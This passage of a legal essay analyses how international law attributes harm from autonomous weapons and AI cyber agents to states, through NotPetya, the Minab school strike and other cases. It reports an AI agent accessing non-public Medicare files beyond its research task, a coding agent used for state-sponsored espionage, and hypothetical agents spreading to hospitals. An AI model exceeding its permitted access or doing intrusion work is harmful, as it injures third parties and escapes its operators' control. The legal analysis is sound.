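The UN General Assembly has also addressed autonomous weapons, reaffirming in resolution 80/57 that states must not use any weapon that they cannot use in compliance with international humanitarian law. It voted on autonomous weapons again in 2026. Such resolutions are recommendations, and the votes alone cannot impose a new rule on State A. They may help show what governments accept as law, but how much they show depends on the wording and on which governments voted against it.

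In November 2026 the CCW Review Conference extended the Geneva work to 2028 and left open whether the result would bind states. Austria's demand for a commitment to a protocol therefore remains unmet. Any protocol governments later agree on would bind only the states that join it, and would not ordinarily apply to strikes that took place before it entered into force.

### Has any government claimed that autonomy excuses it?

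None of the governments that spoke on the responsibility clause on 3 September argued that a weapon's autonomy relieves the state of responsibility. Russia, which sees no need for new restrictions, was the delegation that asked for a fuller statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The United States questioned the meaning of "accountable" but did not object to states remaining responsible. Turkey listed many reservations but did not claim that the software's choices cannot be attributed to anyone.

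Governments that oppose new rules have a good reason not to argue that nobody is responsible when a machine picks the wrong target. Russia says that existing law is adequate, and claiming that nobody is responsible would make the best case for the treaty it does not want. Austria has no use for the argument either, because it wants to keep humans in control.

A government facing a large claim might not stand by what it said in Geneva. But the positions states took there suggest that it would concentrate on denying a breach. It could say that the law did not require constant supervision, that its limits on area and time were enough, or that a careful army could have made the same error. State A could raise all these defences without contradicting anything it had agreed about machines.

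## How do the rules apply to AI agents in cyber operations and to private operators?

The Geneva talks concern weapons that kill people and barely address software that breaks into computers. The American directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyberspace systems, as Haataja (2024) notes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*. Governments discuss cyber operations in separate United Nations talks, where they have agreed that international law applies to such operations but have largely ignored autonomy.

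Some governments plan to use such software anyway. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the White House promised in March 2026 to adopt AI agents rapidly for network defence and "disruption". The article warns that operations may spread beyond their intended scope and that operators may lose control of an agent after releasing it.

### A state agency releases an agent

An autonomous cyber capability is software that pursues a goal without direct, real-time human control. The usual example is Stuxnet, which became public in 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly built it, and it is thought to have damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The plant's computers had no outside connection, so the software had to work without instructions from its makers.

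Stuxnet behaved as its developers had planned, but Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 contest held by an American defence research agency, often surprised its developers. It worked out its own strategy for defending its software and attacking that of its rivals. AI agents based on language models can decide even more for themselves, because a person may state only a goal and let the agent find the steps.

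Suppose State A's intelligence agency releases an AI agent to disable the computers that State B's defence ministry uses to buy missiles. The agent chooses which machines to attack and when, and stops when it detects that the job is done. By then it has also disabled the appointment system of several public hospitals in State C, with which State A has no quarrel.

In a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), Haataja, a lecturer at Griffith University in Australia, finds attribution easy in this case. The intelligence agency is a state organ, so the conduct of the officials who bought, designed, programmed or used the agent is attributable to State A, whether they meant it for attack or defence. Article 7 applies to a disobedient official as it does to a disobedient soldier.

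Schmitt (2020) argues in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* that a military unit's cyber operation is attributable to its state even if the unit could not reasonably have anticipated the consequences. The consequences matter when a tribunal decides whether the state broke a rule. Autonomy may make it harder to find out who was behind an operation, but it does not change the legal test for attribution.

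### Harm that nobody intended

According to Schmitt, the two rules most likely to be broken in cyberspace are the duty to respect other states' sovereignty and the ban on intervening in their affairs. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule there. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that it was only a general principle, and that an operation short of intervention therefore broke no specific rule. France, the Netherlands, Austria, Switzerland and the Czech Republic consider sovereignty a rule, as does Schmitt.

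If there is such a rule, an operation violates it by causing more than trivial physical damage on another state's territory. Schmitt reports a prevailing view that a permanent loss of function also counts, as does damage that forces the victim to repair or replace equipment. France goes much further and treats as a breach any effect that another state produces on French territory by digital means. An operation can also violate sovereignty without doing any damage, by interfering with something only governments do, such as collecting taxes or holding elections.

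Neither version requires intent. Schmitt gives the example of a state that sends autonomous software to map a foreign computer system, and the software unexpectedly damages the system. If the damage is serious enough, the state has violated the other state's sovereignty, even though it only wanted to spy.

Intervention is different because it involves coercion, meaning an attempt to take away another state's choice on a matter it is entitled to decide for itself, so Schmitt treats intent as an implied requirement. In another example, a state steals vaccine research during a pandemic, and the laboratories have to shut down to check their data, which delays the vaccine. By Schmitt's reasoning, this would not be intervention, because the state that stole the research did not intend to change the other state's response to the pandemic.

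State C can therefore complain about the harm to its hospitals even though nobody in State A meant to affect them. Its claim of unlawful intervention would fail, but its sovereignty claim depends on the damage. If the appointment system came back after two days with no lasting harm, that claim might fail too, unless State C could show that running public hospitals is an inherently governmental function. If the agent ruined the equipment, State A would have violated State C's sovereignty.

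State A might reply that it had good reason to believe the agent would stay inside State B. Schmitt calls the law on such mistakes unsettled but would reject the plea, since State C would otherwise suffer the consequences of State A's error. He argues that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more logical it is for that state to bear the risk. This is stricter than Buchan's rule on the use of force, which excludes effects that a reasonable state would not have foreseen.

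If State B had first broken the law, State A might defend its operation against State B as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make a wrongdoer stop or repair the damage. That defense does not cover the harm to State C's hospitals, because State C did nothing wrong. State A could still plead necessity, which can excuse harm to an innocent state if the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of State C, and hospital care may well be one.

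In a 2024 paper, Haataja regards software that automatically hacks back at an attacker as the hardest case. Such software would have to establish who was behind the attack and whether a counter-attack was lawful, perhaps within seconds. Schmitt writes that the International Law Commission and most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding guide to the law on cyber operations, thought that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If the software blames the wrong state, the state that deployed it is responsible for the error.

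### NotPetya

The 2017 malware NotPetya caused harm far beyond its first victims. It appeared in Ukraine that June and spread by itself to companies in many countries, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

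NotPetya did not use AI, but it could reach the Danish company Maersk without anyone selecting Maersk as a target. If Russia's military released NotPetya, Denmark would have no difficulty attributing it to Russia and, on Schmitt's account, would not have to prove that anyone wanted to harm a Danish company. Even under a rule that required foreseeability, Russia would struggle to argue that the spread was unforeseeable. Marques argues that Stuxnet's spread beyond its target was foreseeable because the risk is inherent in some kinds of malware, and this argument applies at least as well to NotPetya.

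It would be harder to show that the harm was serious enough for a breach. A computer that works again once its software is reinstalled has not permanently lost its function or needed hardware repairs. Denmark would have to argue that rebuilding a whole company's network is as serious as either. Its case would be easier under the French approach, but it would have no case under the British one. In its statement on NotPetya, Britain accused Russia of disregarding Ukrainian sovereignty. Three months later, its attorney general denied that sovereignty was a separate rule.

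### When the operator is not part of the state

States often leave hacking to companies, criminals or volunteers, whose conduct is not ordinarily attributed to the state. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) sets out the exceptions. Three of the ILC Articles matter most, and they differ in how they treat an operator who exceeds its authority or instructions.

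| Basis | What the injured state must show | If the operator goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5: delegated power | The law of the state gave the operator governmental authority, and the operator was exercising it in an official capacity | Still attributable, as with a state organ |
| Article 8: instructions | The state told the operator to carry out the operation | Attributable if the excess was incidental to the mission, not if it was clearly beyond it |
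| Article 8: direction or control | The state directed or controlled the particular operation, and the conduct was an integral part of it | Attributable while the control lasts, even if the operator ignored a particular instruction |
| Article 11: adoption | The state acknowledged the conduct and adopted it as its own | Attributable only as far as the state adopted it |

Article 5 would cover a company that the law authorises to defend government networks. In an example from the *Tallinn Manual*, the company is allowed only to block attacks, but it hacks back. The state is responsible because hacking back was incidental to the defence work. If the company used its access to commit crimes for its own profit, the state would not be responsible under this article.

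A state is responsible for conduct under Article 11 only if it adopts that conduct clearly and explicitly, at the highest level of government; praise alone is not enough. In the Tehran hostages case, Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved the embassy's occupation and decided to keep the hostages there, and the ICJ held that this turned the militants' continuing occupation into an act of Iran. By contrast, Haataja cites other scholars' view that American officials' remarks to the press about Stuxnet would not have amounted to adoption.

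### How much control is enough?

Most disputes about hackers who work for a state would fall under Article 8, where the hardest question is how much control the state must have had. *Nicaragua* set the stricter test, which requires effective control of the particular operation.

In 1999 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal used a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. The judges held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. A state has such control if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military activities, even if it does not direct each operation.

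In its 2007 *Bosnia Genocide* judgment, the ICJ accepted that the overall control test might be suitable for classifying a war but rejected it for state responsibility, because it stretched the necessary connection between a state and the conduct "almost to breaking point". The court required any instructions to relate to each operation in which violations occurred, not just to a group's activities in general. It found that the evidence did not show that Belgrade had instructed or effectively controlled the massacres at Srebrenica.

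Some scholars prefer the overall control test for cyber operations because states can deliberately keep their involvement below the stricter threshold. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say that the law has changed. They also doubt that overall control would solve the problem, since the test was made for organised armed groups and many hacker groups are only loosely organised. At present, Article 8 does not make a state responsible merely because it funds hackers, gives them tools, shelters them or tolerates what they do.

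The *Tallinn Manual* describes effective control as including the power to order an operation to stop, but stopping it may be impossible after a contractor has released an autonomous agent into a closed network. Haataja answers that the test is whether the state had effective control of the contractor when the contractor programmed and deployed the agent. This seems right, because otherwise a state could avoid responsibility by insisting on an agent that nobody could recall.

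### A contractor's excess and an agent's choices

Suppose State A's government hires a private company to disable the computers State B uses to buy missiles, and the company's AI agent also disables hospitals in State C. If State A's intelligence agency had run the agent itself, State C could attribute the whole operation to State A. Because a company ran it, State C has to show that the damage to the hospitals was incidental to what the company was hired to do.

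In one *Tallinn Manual* example, a state authorises a company to attack another state's industrial systems, and the malware spreads to a third state. The third state can attribute the damage to the state that authorised the attack. In another example, the company takes malware it produced for one target and uses it against a different country, and that attack is not attributable to the state. State C's case looks more like the accidental spread in the first example, and Haataja would attribute it to State A if the agent was still pursuing the goal the company had given it.

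Haataja goes further in discussing software that a state has made a legal person. Because such software can act only according to its programming, Haataja concludes that it cannot act outside its instructions and that everything it does is incidental to its mission. This conclusion is too broad, because an action can serve a mission and still exceed the instructions. A burglar hired to photograph a document might burn down the office to hide the break-in, which could be clearly beyond what the client had asked for. Similarly, software always runs as its code and data determine, but a government that hires a company has usually approved a task, not every action the code makes possible.

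The commission's commentary adds that a state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. If State A had hired the company only to collect public information about missile prices, and the agent broke into State B's ministry to find the prices, State A would have a good argument that the break-in was not its act, but it could not make that argument about its own intelligence agency.

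The agent's choices also make it harder to establish what State A ordered. If a human contractor goes beyond the order, a tribunal can ask why. Greed or a private grudge suggests a separate purpose, while an attempt to finish the job suggests the contractor was still pursuing the state's purpose. An agent has no private motives to examine, so the tribunal has to compare the government's order with the task the company gave the agent, and then with what the agent did. The order may have been only a sentence long, and the agent may have taken thousands of steps.

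A vague order can help State C. James Crawford, the commission's last special rapporteur on state responsibility, argued that when instructions are open-ended, acts that conceivably fall within them may be attributable to the state. A government that tells a contractor to "use whatever access you can get" is therefore more likely to be held responsible than one that lists the permitted systems. But the ICJ's requirement of instructions for each operation supports the opposite conclusion, and it remains unclear how specific those instructions must be.

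State A might instead try to separate itself from the agent by registering it as a legal person, like a company. In 2016 a European Parliament report suggested considering "electronic persons" for advanced robots, though for the purposes of civil liability. Haataja thinks this would not free the state from responsibility, because an entity's actual relationship with the state matters under international law, not just its status under domestic law. People would still have to create the agent and give it a goal. If they worked for State A, State C could start its case with their conduct.

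### The campaign that Anthropic reported

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, described an operation it had detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic assessed as Chinese state-sponsored had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

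The agent determined much of the detail, but people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including what data to take. Attribution depends on the people who directed the agent, so China would have a weak argument if it claimed that the software had acted alone.

A state whose government agency was among the victims would need to identify those people and establish their connection to China. If they were intelligence officers, their conduct would be attributable to China under Article 4. If they worked for a company, the state would have to show that Chinese law had given the company governmental authority, or that officials had instructed, directed or controlled this operation. "State-sponsored" is not a legal category, and sponsorship alone would not meet the test in Article 8. Anthropic's report does not set out evidence of the connection to China. A contract, an order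 naming the targets or payments tied to particular intrusions would help a claimant much more than the label.

The victim would also have to prove a breach. Schmitt writes that lawyers do not generally regard cyber espionage in itself as an internationally wrongful act, although some, including Buchan, disagree. Unless the intrusions damaged systems or interfered with a government function, the victim would probably have to rely on a broad view of sovereignty like France's.

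### The Medicare breach

The Australian case of June 2026 has an identified operator but no known state behind it. The Australian government said that an agent belonging to OpenAI, an American AI company, had accessed public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Officials said the agent had been working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to Services Australia to 10 September. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records.

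The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* treats the episode as an AI model breaking into a government system of its own volition. If a state had run the agent, the intrusion could have violated sovereignty even without intent. But OpenAI is a private company, and the rule on sovereignty binds states. OpenAI may be liable under Australian or American law, but Australia would need to link the intrusion to a government before it could bring a claim under the ILC Articles.

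A company's nationality does not make its conduct attributable to its home state, so Australia could not hold the United States responsible merely because OpenAI is based there. Australia could try to show that American law had given OpenAI governmental authority and that the agent was exercising it, but a health research task does not suggest this. Alternatively, under Article 8, it could try to prove that American officials had instructed, directed or controlled the work that led to the breach. A government contract for other work would not be enough. Under Article 11, the American government would have to adopt the breach as its own. Nothing publicly known supports attribution on any of these grounds.

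If an American government laboratory had given the same agent the same task, Australia could attribute the breach to the United States without showing that anyone had told the agent to enter the portal. Australia would still have to show that reading non-public files, without damaging anything, violated its sovereignty. With OpenAI as the operator, the claim fails earlier, at attribution.

### Due diligence

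If State B cannot attribute an attack to State A, it can claim that State A breached its duty of due diligence by knowingly letting others launch the attack from its territory. The ICJ relied on this duty in *Corfu Channel*. Under it, State A is responsible only for its own failure to act.

The *Tallinn Manual* applies the duty to cyber operations that have serious adverse consequences for another state. The host state breaches the duty only if it knew or should have known about the operation and failed to take feasible steps to stop it. Most of the manual's experts did not think that states had to monitor their networks or take general preventive measures.

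Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands say it does. Israel, New Zealand and Britain have doubted that state practice has established such a rule. They can point to a 2015 report by a United Nations group of governmental experts, which listed among its voluntary norms that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. That norm would have been largely unnecessary if states were already bound by such a duty.

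Supporters reply that this general duty applies to a state's territory, including the computers on it, so nobody has to prove a separate rule for cyberspace. This is the better argument in principle. States agreed in 2021, in another United Nations report, that voluntary norms do not replace or alter their legal obligations. But the objections still weaken a claim against a government that has consistently denied the duty, and even supporters of the duty have not agreed on how much a state must do.

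The dispute also affects how a victim state may respond. It may take countermeasures only against a state that has broken international law. Schmitt suggests that a victim state might direct them at private hackers if the hackers' host state has breached its due diligence obligation. If there is no such obligation, the victim state may have to rely on necessity, which is much harder to establish.

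In the espionage case, a victim that could not prove the hackers worked for the Chinese government could argue instead that China breached its duty of due diligence. It would need evidence that the hackers operated from Chinese territory, that Chinese authorities knew or should have known, and that the authorities could have stopped them. It would also have to argue that the data theft was serious enough for that duty to apply. A claim against the United States based on the hackers' use of an American company's AI would be even weaker. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and informed the authorities, so there is little sign that the American government knew of the campaign and let it continue.

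In the Medicare case, Australia would have to show that the American government knew or should have known about the agent's access while there was still time to act. OpenAI did not notify the Australian agency until September, and no public evidence shows that American officials knew in June. The reported consequences also seem too limited to meet the *Tallinn Manual*'s threshold.

Australia could argue for a wider duty under which states must make AI companies supervise their agents before anything goes wrong. That would suit agents better, since one may finish its task before any official hears about it. But it would require the preventive measures that most of the manual's experts rejected, and Gupta concedes that the established rule on cross-border harm is largely limited to physical consequences. Governments would also have to settle which state owed the duty when the company, its servers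 and the person who set the task were in three different countries.

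## Can an injured state or victim establish responsibility and obtain a remedy?

The user of a weapon is usually an army, which makes attribution to a state legally easier than for a private company's AI agent. But a claimant still has to show which army used the weapon and what its people did. State B could be right on every legal point about the ambulance and still recover nothing, because State A holds the evidence or no court can hear the claim.

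### Whose weapon was it?

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to question, and if its radio was off, there may be no signal to trace. Fragments can identify the model, but armies sell and give away weapons, so the country that made the aircraft may not be the one that launched it.

The best-known report of an autonomous weapon attacking people concerns Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting near Tripoli a year earlier between the internationally recognised government, which Turkey backed, and the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. The panel added that the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

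The panel did not describe a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, or name anyone who died in one, though some newspapers took its account to mean that a robot had decided to kill someone for the first time. The munition can also fly under an operator's control, and STM's chief executive later told the newspaper Nikkei that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

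A family seeking compensation for a death in these attacks would need to know whether Turkish or Libyan personnel launched the munition. Even if they found out, the attack may have been lawful if their relative was a fighter in a retreating convoy, regardless of how the software found him.

The panel did find that Turkey had breached the embargo by supplying the weapon. To do so, it needed to know only that the Kargu-2 came from Turkey and was in Libya. A claimant who cannot prove how a strike happened may therefore have a stronger case if they rely on an obligation the state breached before the strike.

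### What the aircraft was set to do

Once State B has identified the aircraft as State A's, it needs records of the flight and of the preparations for it.

| Record | What it could show | Link it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Launch order and unit log | Who activated the aircraft, and on whose authority | Act and attribution |
| Mission file with target profile, search area, time limit and permitted number of strikes | What risk the officers accepted | Breach |
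| Flight track and navigation log | Where the aircraft left its area, and whether it had lost its satellite signal | Breach and causation; any plea of force majeure |
| Sensor data and match score | What the aircraft detected, and how closely it fitted the profile | Breach and causation |
| Software version, test results and legal review | What the army knew about errors | Breach |
| Supervisor's screen recording and radio log | Whether anyone could have recalled the aircraft | Breach by omission |
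| Medical records and repair bills | What State B and the victims lost | Causation and remedy |

State B has the medical records and repair bills, but State A has nearly all the other evidence. The mission file would show whether the officers had carelessly drawn the search area across the border. If they had not, the navigation log might show that the aircraft lost its satellite signal and drifted.

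Some of this evidence may not survive. A loitering munition destroys its memory when it explodes, so its sensor data survive only if it transmitted them first. An army that switches off the radio link to avoid detection also loses the best record of what happened.

The software version matters because engineers may update the program long before a hearing. Gaeta cites a warning by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that a flaw in one system is likely to exist in every identical system. Scharre was worried about a whole fleet failing at once, but a shared flaw can also help a claimant, because investigators could feed the recorded sensor data to another aircraft running the same version and see whether it makes the same mistake.

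### Secrets and opaque software

State A may refuse to hand over any evidence, and the ICJ has little power to make it. The court can ask a government for documents and formally note a refusal. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld naval orders about its warships' passage, citing secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events showed. In the *Bosnia Genocide* case, Serbia produced minutes of its defence council with passages blacked out, and the court did not order it to supply the full text.

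Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, wanted an inquiry into the American missile strike on an Iranian school to examine all the available information "irrespective of its classification", including mission records and the weapon's fuse setting. A government's own investigators can do that, but an opposing state usually cannot unless the government agrees to let judges or cleared experts see the material in private.

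Even if engineers cannot explain why a neural network mistook an ambulance for a truck, State B does not need that explanation to prove that the aircraft struck the ambulance. State B needs to know more about the software if its case depends on what State A should have foreseen. Even then, a test showing how often the software makes this kind of error would be more useful than a theory about why it made this one.

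Bo and colleagues recommend that states identify technical features that make it easier or harder for investigators to trace a violation to people. An obvious candidate would be a feature that records each match and sends a copy off the aircraft.

### Who has to prove what

A state that asserts a fact normally has to prove it, and the American claim in *Oil Platforms* failed because the evidence about who had laid a mine was inconclusive. The ICJ requires stronger proof for more serious charges, and in *Bosnia Genocide* it required "fully conclusive" evidence. Unless State B has very good evidence of a plan, it would therefore be wise to argue that State A took too little care, rather than that State A attacked the ambulance on purpose.

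International courts have eased the burden of proof in some situations. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ allowed a victim to rely more freely on inference when the other state's exclusive control of its territory prevents direct proof. State A's control of its data has a similar effect, although the court has not extended the reasoning to such control. In *Diallo* (2010), a case about a Guinean businessman whom the Congo had detained and expelled, the ICJ held that the burden depends on the kind of fact in dispute. A public authority can usually show that it followed a procedure, while the other side may be unable to prove that it did not. On that reasoning, State A should have to produce its weapons review, because State B can hardly prove that none exists.

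A claimant may not have to identify the person who made the mistake, either. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The judges did not decide exactly who had fired the missile, because Russia was answerable for both the separatists and its own soldiers there. They thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. They found a violation because Russia had taken no measures to ensure that crews identified targets accurately. State B could make the same argument without knowing which engineer or officer caused the wrong match. Russia said it would ignore the judgment.

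### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the number at 168.

The weapon in this strike was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to a target selected before launch, and the AI involved was decision support, so the strike was not autonomous. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the American military's AI targeting system, had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. That is an informed opinion, not a finding, but nobody has produced evidence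 that software launched the missiles by itself.

Outsiders have established a good deal without American records. Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) describes satellite images showing that in 2016 a wall went up between the school and the rest of the compound, a separate street entrance opened and two watchtowers came down. By August 2017 the courtyard had football markings. Anyone who checked recent images would have had strong reason to doubt that the building was still part of the base.

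The UN mission published its report on 17 September. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission's investigators found seven points of detonation across the school and the base. The school was hit twice within a short time, and the second strike hit the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. The mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, which does not mean that the Americans knew it was a school. It argued that they aimed at a building they had not properly checked.

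The mission used the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a court would apply. The United States did not reply to its questions, and the mission acknowledged this limitation in a passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and the Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility for the strike.

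Satellite images and fragments cannot show who put the school on a target list, how old the pictures in front of that person were, or how long anyone spent checking Maven's recommendation. The American military should know, as it appointed a general from outside the chain of command to investigate, Lawfare reported. By July, members of Congress were demanding the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that officials would withhold the findings until after the 3 November election. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

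Accounts of the cause therefore rely on leaks. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises what officials involved in the review told Bloomberg. The only cause given in the title is AI, but the officials listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staff cuts. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

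The dispute over Maven matters less to Iran's legal position than the publicity suggests. American forces fired the missiles, so attribution is straightforward. On breach, Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that the duty to verify a target covers the whole process, including the stage at which software classifies objects. If Maven labelled the school as part of the base because its data were old, the failure occurred at that stage. But an analyst relying on the same data without Maven would have made the same mistake, and Iran's best argument would still be that a feasible check would have revealed a school.

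### Finding a court

The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented, through a general declaration, a treaty or an agreement about the particular dispute. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, during the *Nicaragua* case. The friendship treaty that Iran used to bring *Oil Platforms* ended in 2019. The Geneva Conventions contain no clause referring disputes to the court. Iran therefore has no obvious way to sue over Minab, and the United States can veto any measure in the Security Council.

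State B might be able to sue if both it and State A had made general declarations accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but governments often exclude military matters from these declarations. Germany's, for example, excludes disputes connected with sending its armed forces abroad. If no court has jurisdiction, State B can still negotiate, take countermeasures or propose arbitration, but these all work better for a strong state than for a weak one.

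Governments sometimes create a special body to handle compensation claims after a war. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council held Iraq liable for the direct losses the invasion caused, and a commission paid out about $52 billion. It accepted claims for damage from military operations by either side. Claimants did not have to show that a particular missile strike had violated IHL, because Iraq's liability rested on the invasion itself. Under that model, it would not matter whether software or an officer had picked the target. The Opinio Juris post considers the attack on Iran an act of aggression, and if a tribunal agreed, Iran could seek compensation for the school without proving anything about target verification. But Iraq paid because it had lost the war and the Council was united against it, and neither is true of the United States.

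Victims who sue a foreign state in national courts face state immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not ordinarily try another state for its official acts. Italian courts had allowed claims against Germany over Nazi atrocities, and in *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012) the ICJ held that this violated Germany's immunity. The rule protects a state even when its armed forces have committed grave crimes on the territory of the country where the victims sue. The judges stressed that immunity determines only whether a foreign court may hear the case, not whether the state was responsible. Two years later, Italy's constitutional court refused to give effect to the ruling, but most countries have not followed Italy's example.

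The ICJ confined its decision to acts during an armed conflict. If State A and State B were at peace when the aircraft crossed the border, the victims' families might have a better chance in State B's courts, since many countries make an exception to state immunity for injuries in their own territory. But some of those countries exclude foreign armed forces from the exception.

State A cannot claim foreign immunity in its own courts, but governments have other protections there. American law excludes claims against the government that arise from combat or in a foreign country. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim by relatives of people killed in an airstrike that a German colonel had ordered near Kunduz, Afghanistan. It held that the ordinary law on official liability does not cover military operations abroad.

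The families may therefore depend on their government to claim for them, and that government decides whether to bring, settle or drop the claim. The families in Minab would then depend on a government that the same UN mission accused of crimes against humanity towards its own people.

### When no individual is guilty

A criminal trial can fail even if the evidence is complete, because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who sent the aircraft to look for army trucks did not mean to hit an ambulance and may not have known that the aircraft would hit one. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, but Bo and colleagues regard the question of whether it is enough as unsettled. They add that the war crime of indiscriminate attack has no agreed international definition and that failing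 to take precautions is not itself a crime.

Prosecuting a programmer would also be difficult because a war crime needs a connection to an armed conflict, and Gaeta points out that programmers usually work in peacetime, before anyone knows where an army will use the weapon. One possible answer is to treat the duty to review new weapons as binding on the individuals involved, but Gaeta presents this only as an idea for further study.

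Command responsibility does not fill the gap either, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. An aircraft cannot commit a crime, so if no soldier committed one, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish.

Lawyers have already had this argument about the strike on the Minab school, where people were closely involved. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), a news article, the UN mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and found recklessness. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission should have said more to make the case convincing. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further and argues that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that this failure was so plain that the people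 responsible would struggle to deny that they accepted the risk.

Iran's claim against the United States does not depend on who is right in this disagreement, because Iran would have to show that American forces failed to take a feasible precaution, whatever anyone intended. An autonomous weapon widens the difference between cases that require proof of intent and cases that do not, because it removes the person who looked at the target, who would have provided most of the evidence of intent.

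### Is a claim against the state enough?

Apart from Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection that it condemns nobody, reparation has practical drawbacks. Taxpayers provide the money, and the officers who took the risk may lose nothing. Payment can also take a long time. The ICJ did not fix Uganda's $325 million debt to the Congo until 2022, nearly nineteen years after Ugandan troops withdrew.

But besides owing money, State A could have to end a continuing breach and guarantee non-repetition, and for software these duties may be more useful than a conviction. If every aircraft in State A's fleet confuses ambulances with trucks, imprisoning one officer won't fix the fault, but State B could demand that State A ground the fleet until tests show that engineers have fixed it.

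The aftermath of Minab shows why it matters that someone can insist on this. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes may well be an improvement, but the military chose them itself without publishing its account of what went wrong, so outsiders cannot tell whether they address the cause.

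State responsibility can also lead back to individuals. The International Law Commission lists disciplinary or criminal action against the people involved as a possible form of satisfaction, which is a remedy for harm that money cannot repair. The criticism is strongest on enforcement, because a state that faces no court can withhold both the guarantee and the money.

### War torts and a fallen satellite

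An autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2016 Crootof proposed treating such events as "war torts", serious violations of IHL for which the state that used the weapon would be strictly liable, whether or not anyone was at fault. National laws often impose strict liability for blasting and other unusually dangerous activities, partly because the person who profits from the danger is also best placed to reduce it. In 2022 Crootof extended the proposal to all civilian harm in armed conflict, whether the act was lawful or unlawful and whatever weapon was used.

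States have accepted strict liability for space objects, one kind of machine that can escape their control. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space is "absolutely liable" for damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim state does not have to prove a mistake. A state counts as a launching state if it launched the object, paid for the launch or provided the territory or facility, so it cannot easily shift the liability to a contractor.

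In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. The search and clean-up cost about C$14 million, and Canada claimed roughly C$6 million for the extra expense. Canada based its claim on the convention and on the violation of its territory. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in final settlement, without admitting liability.

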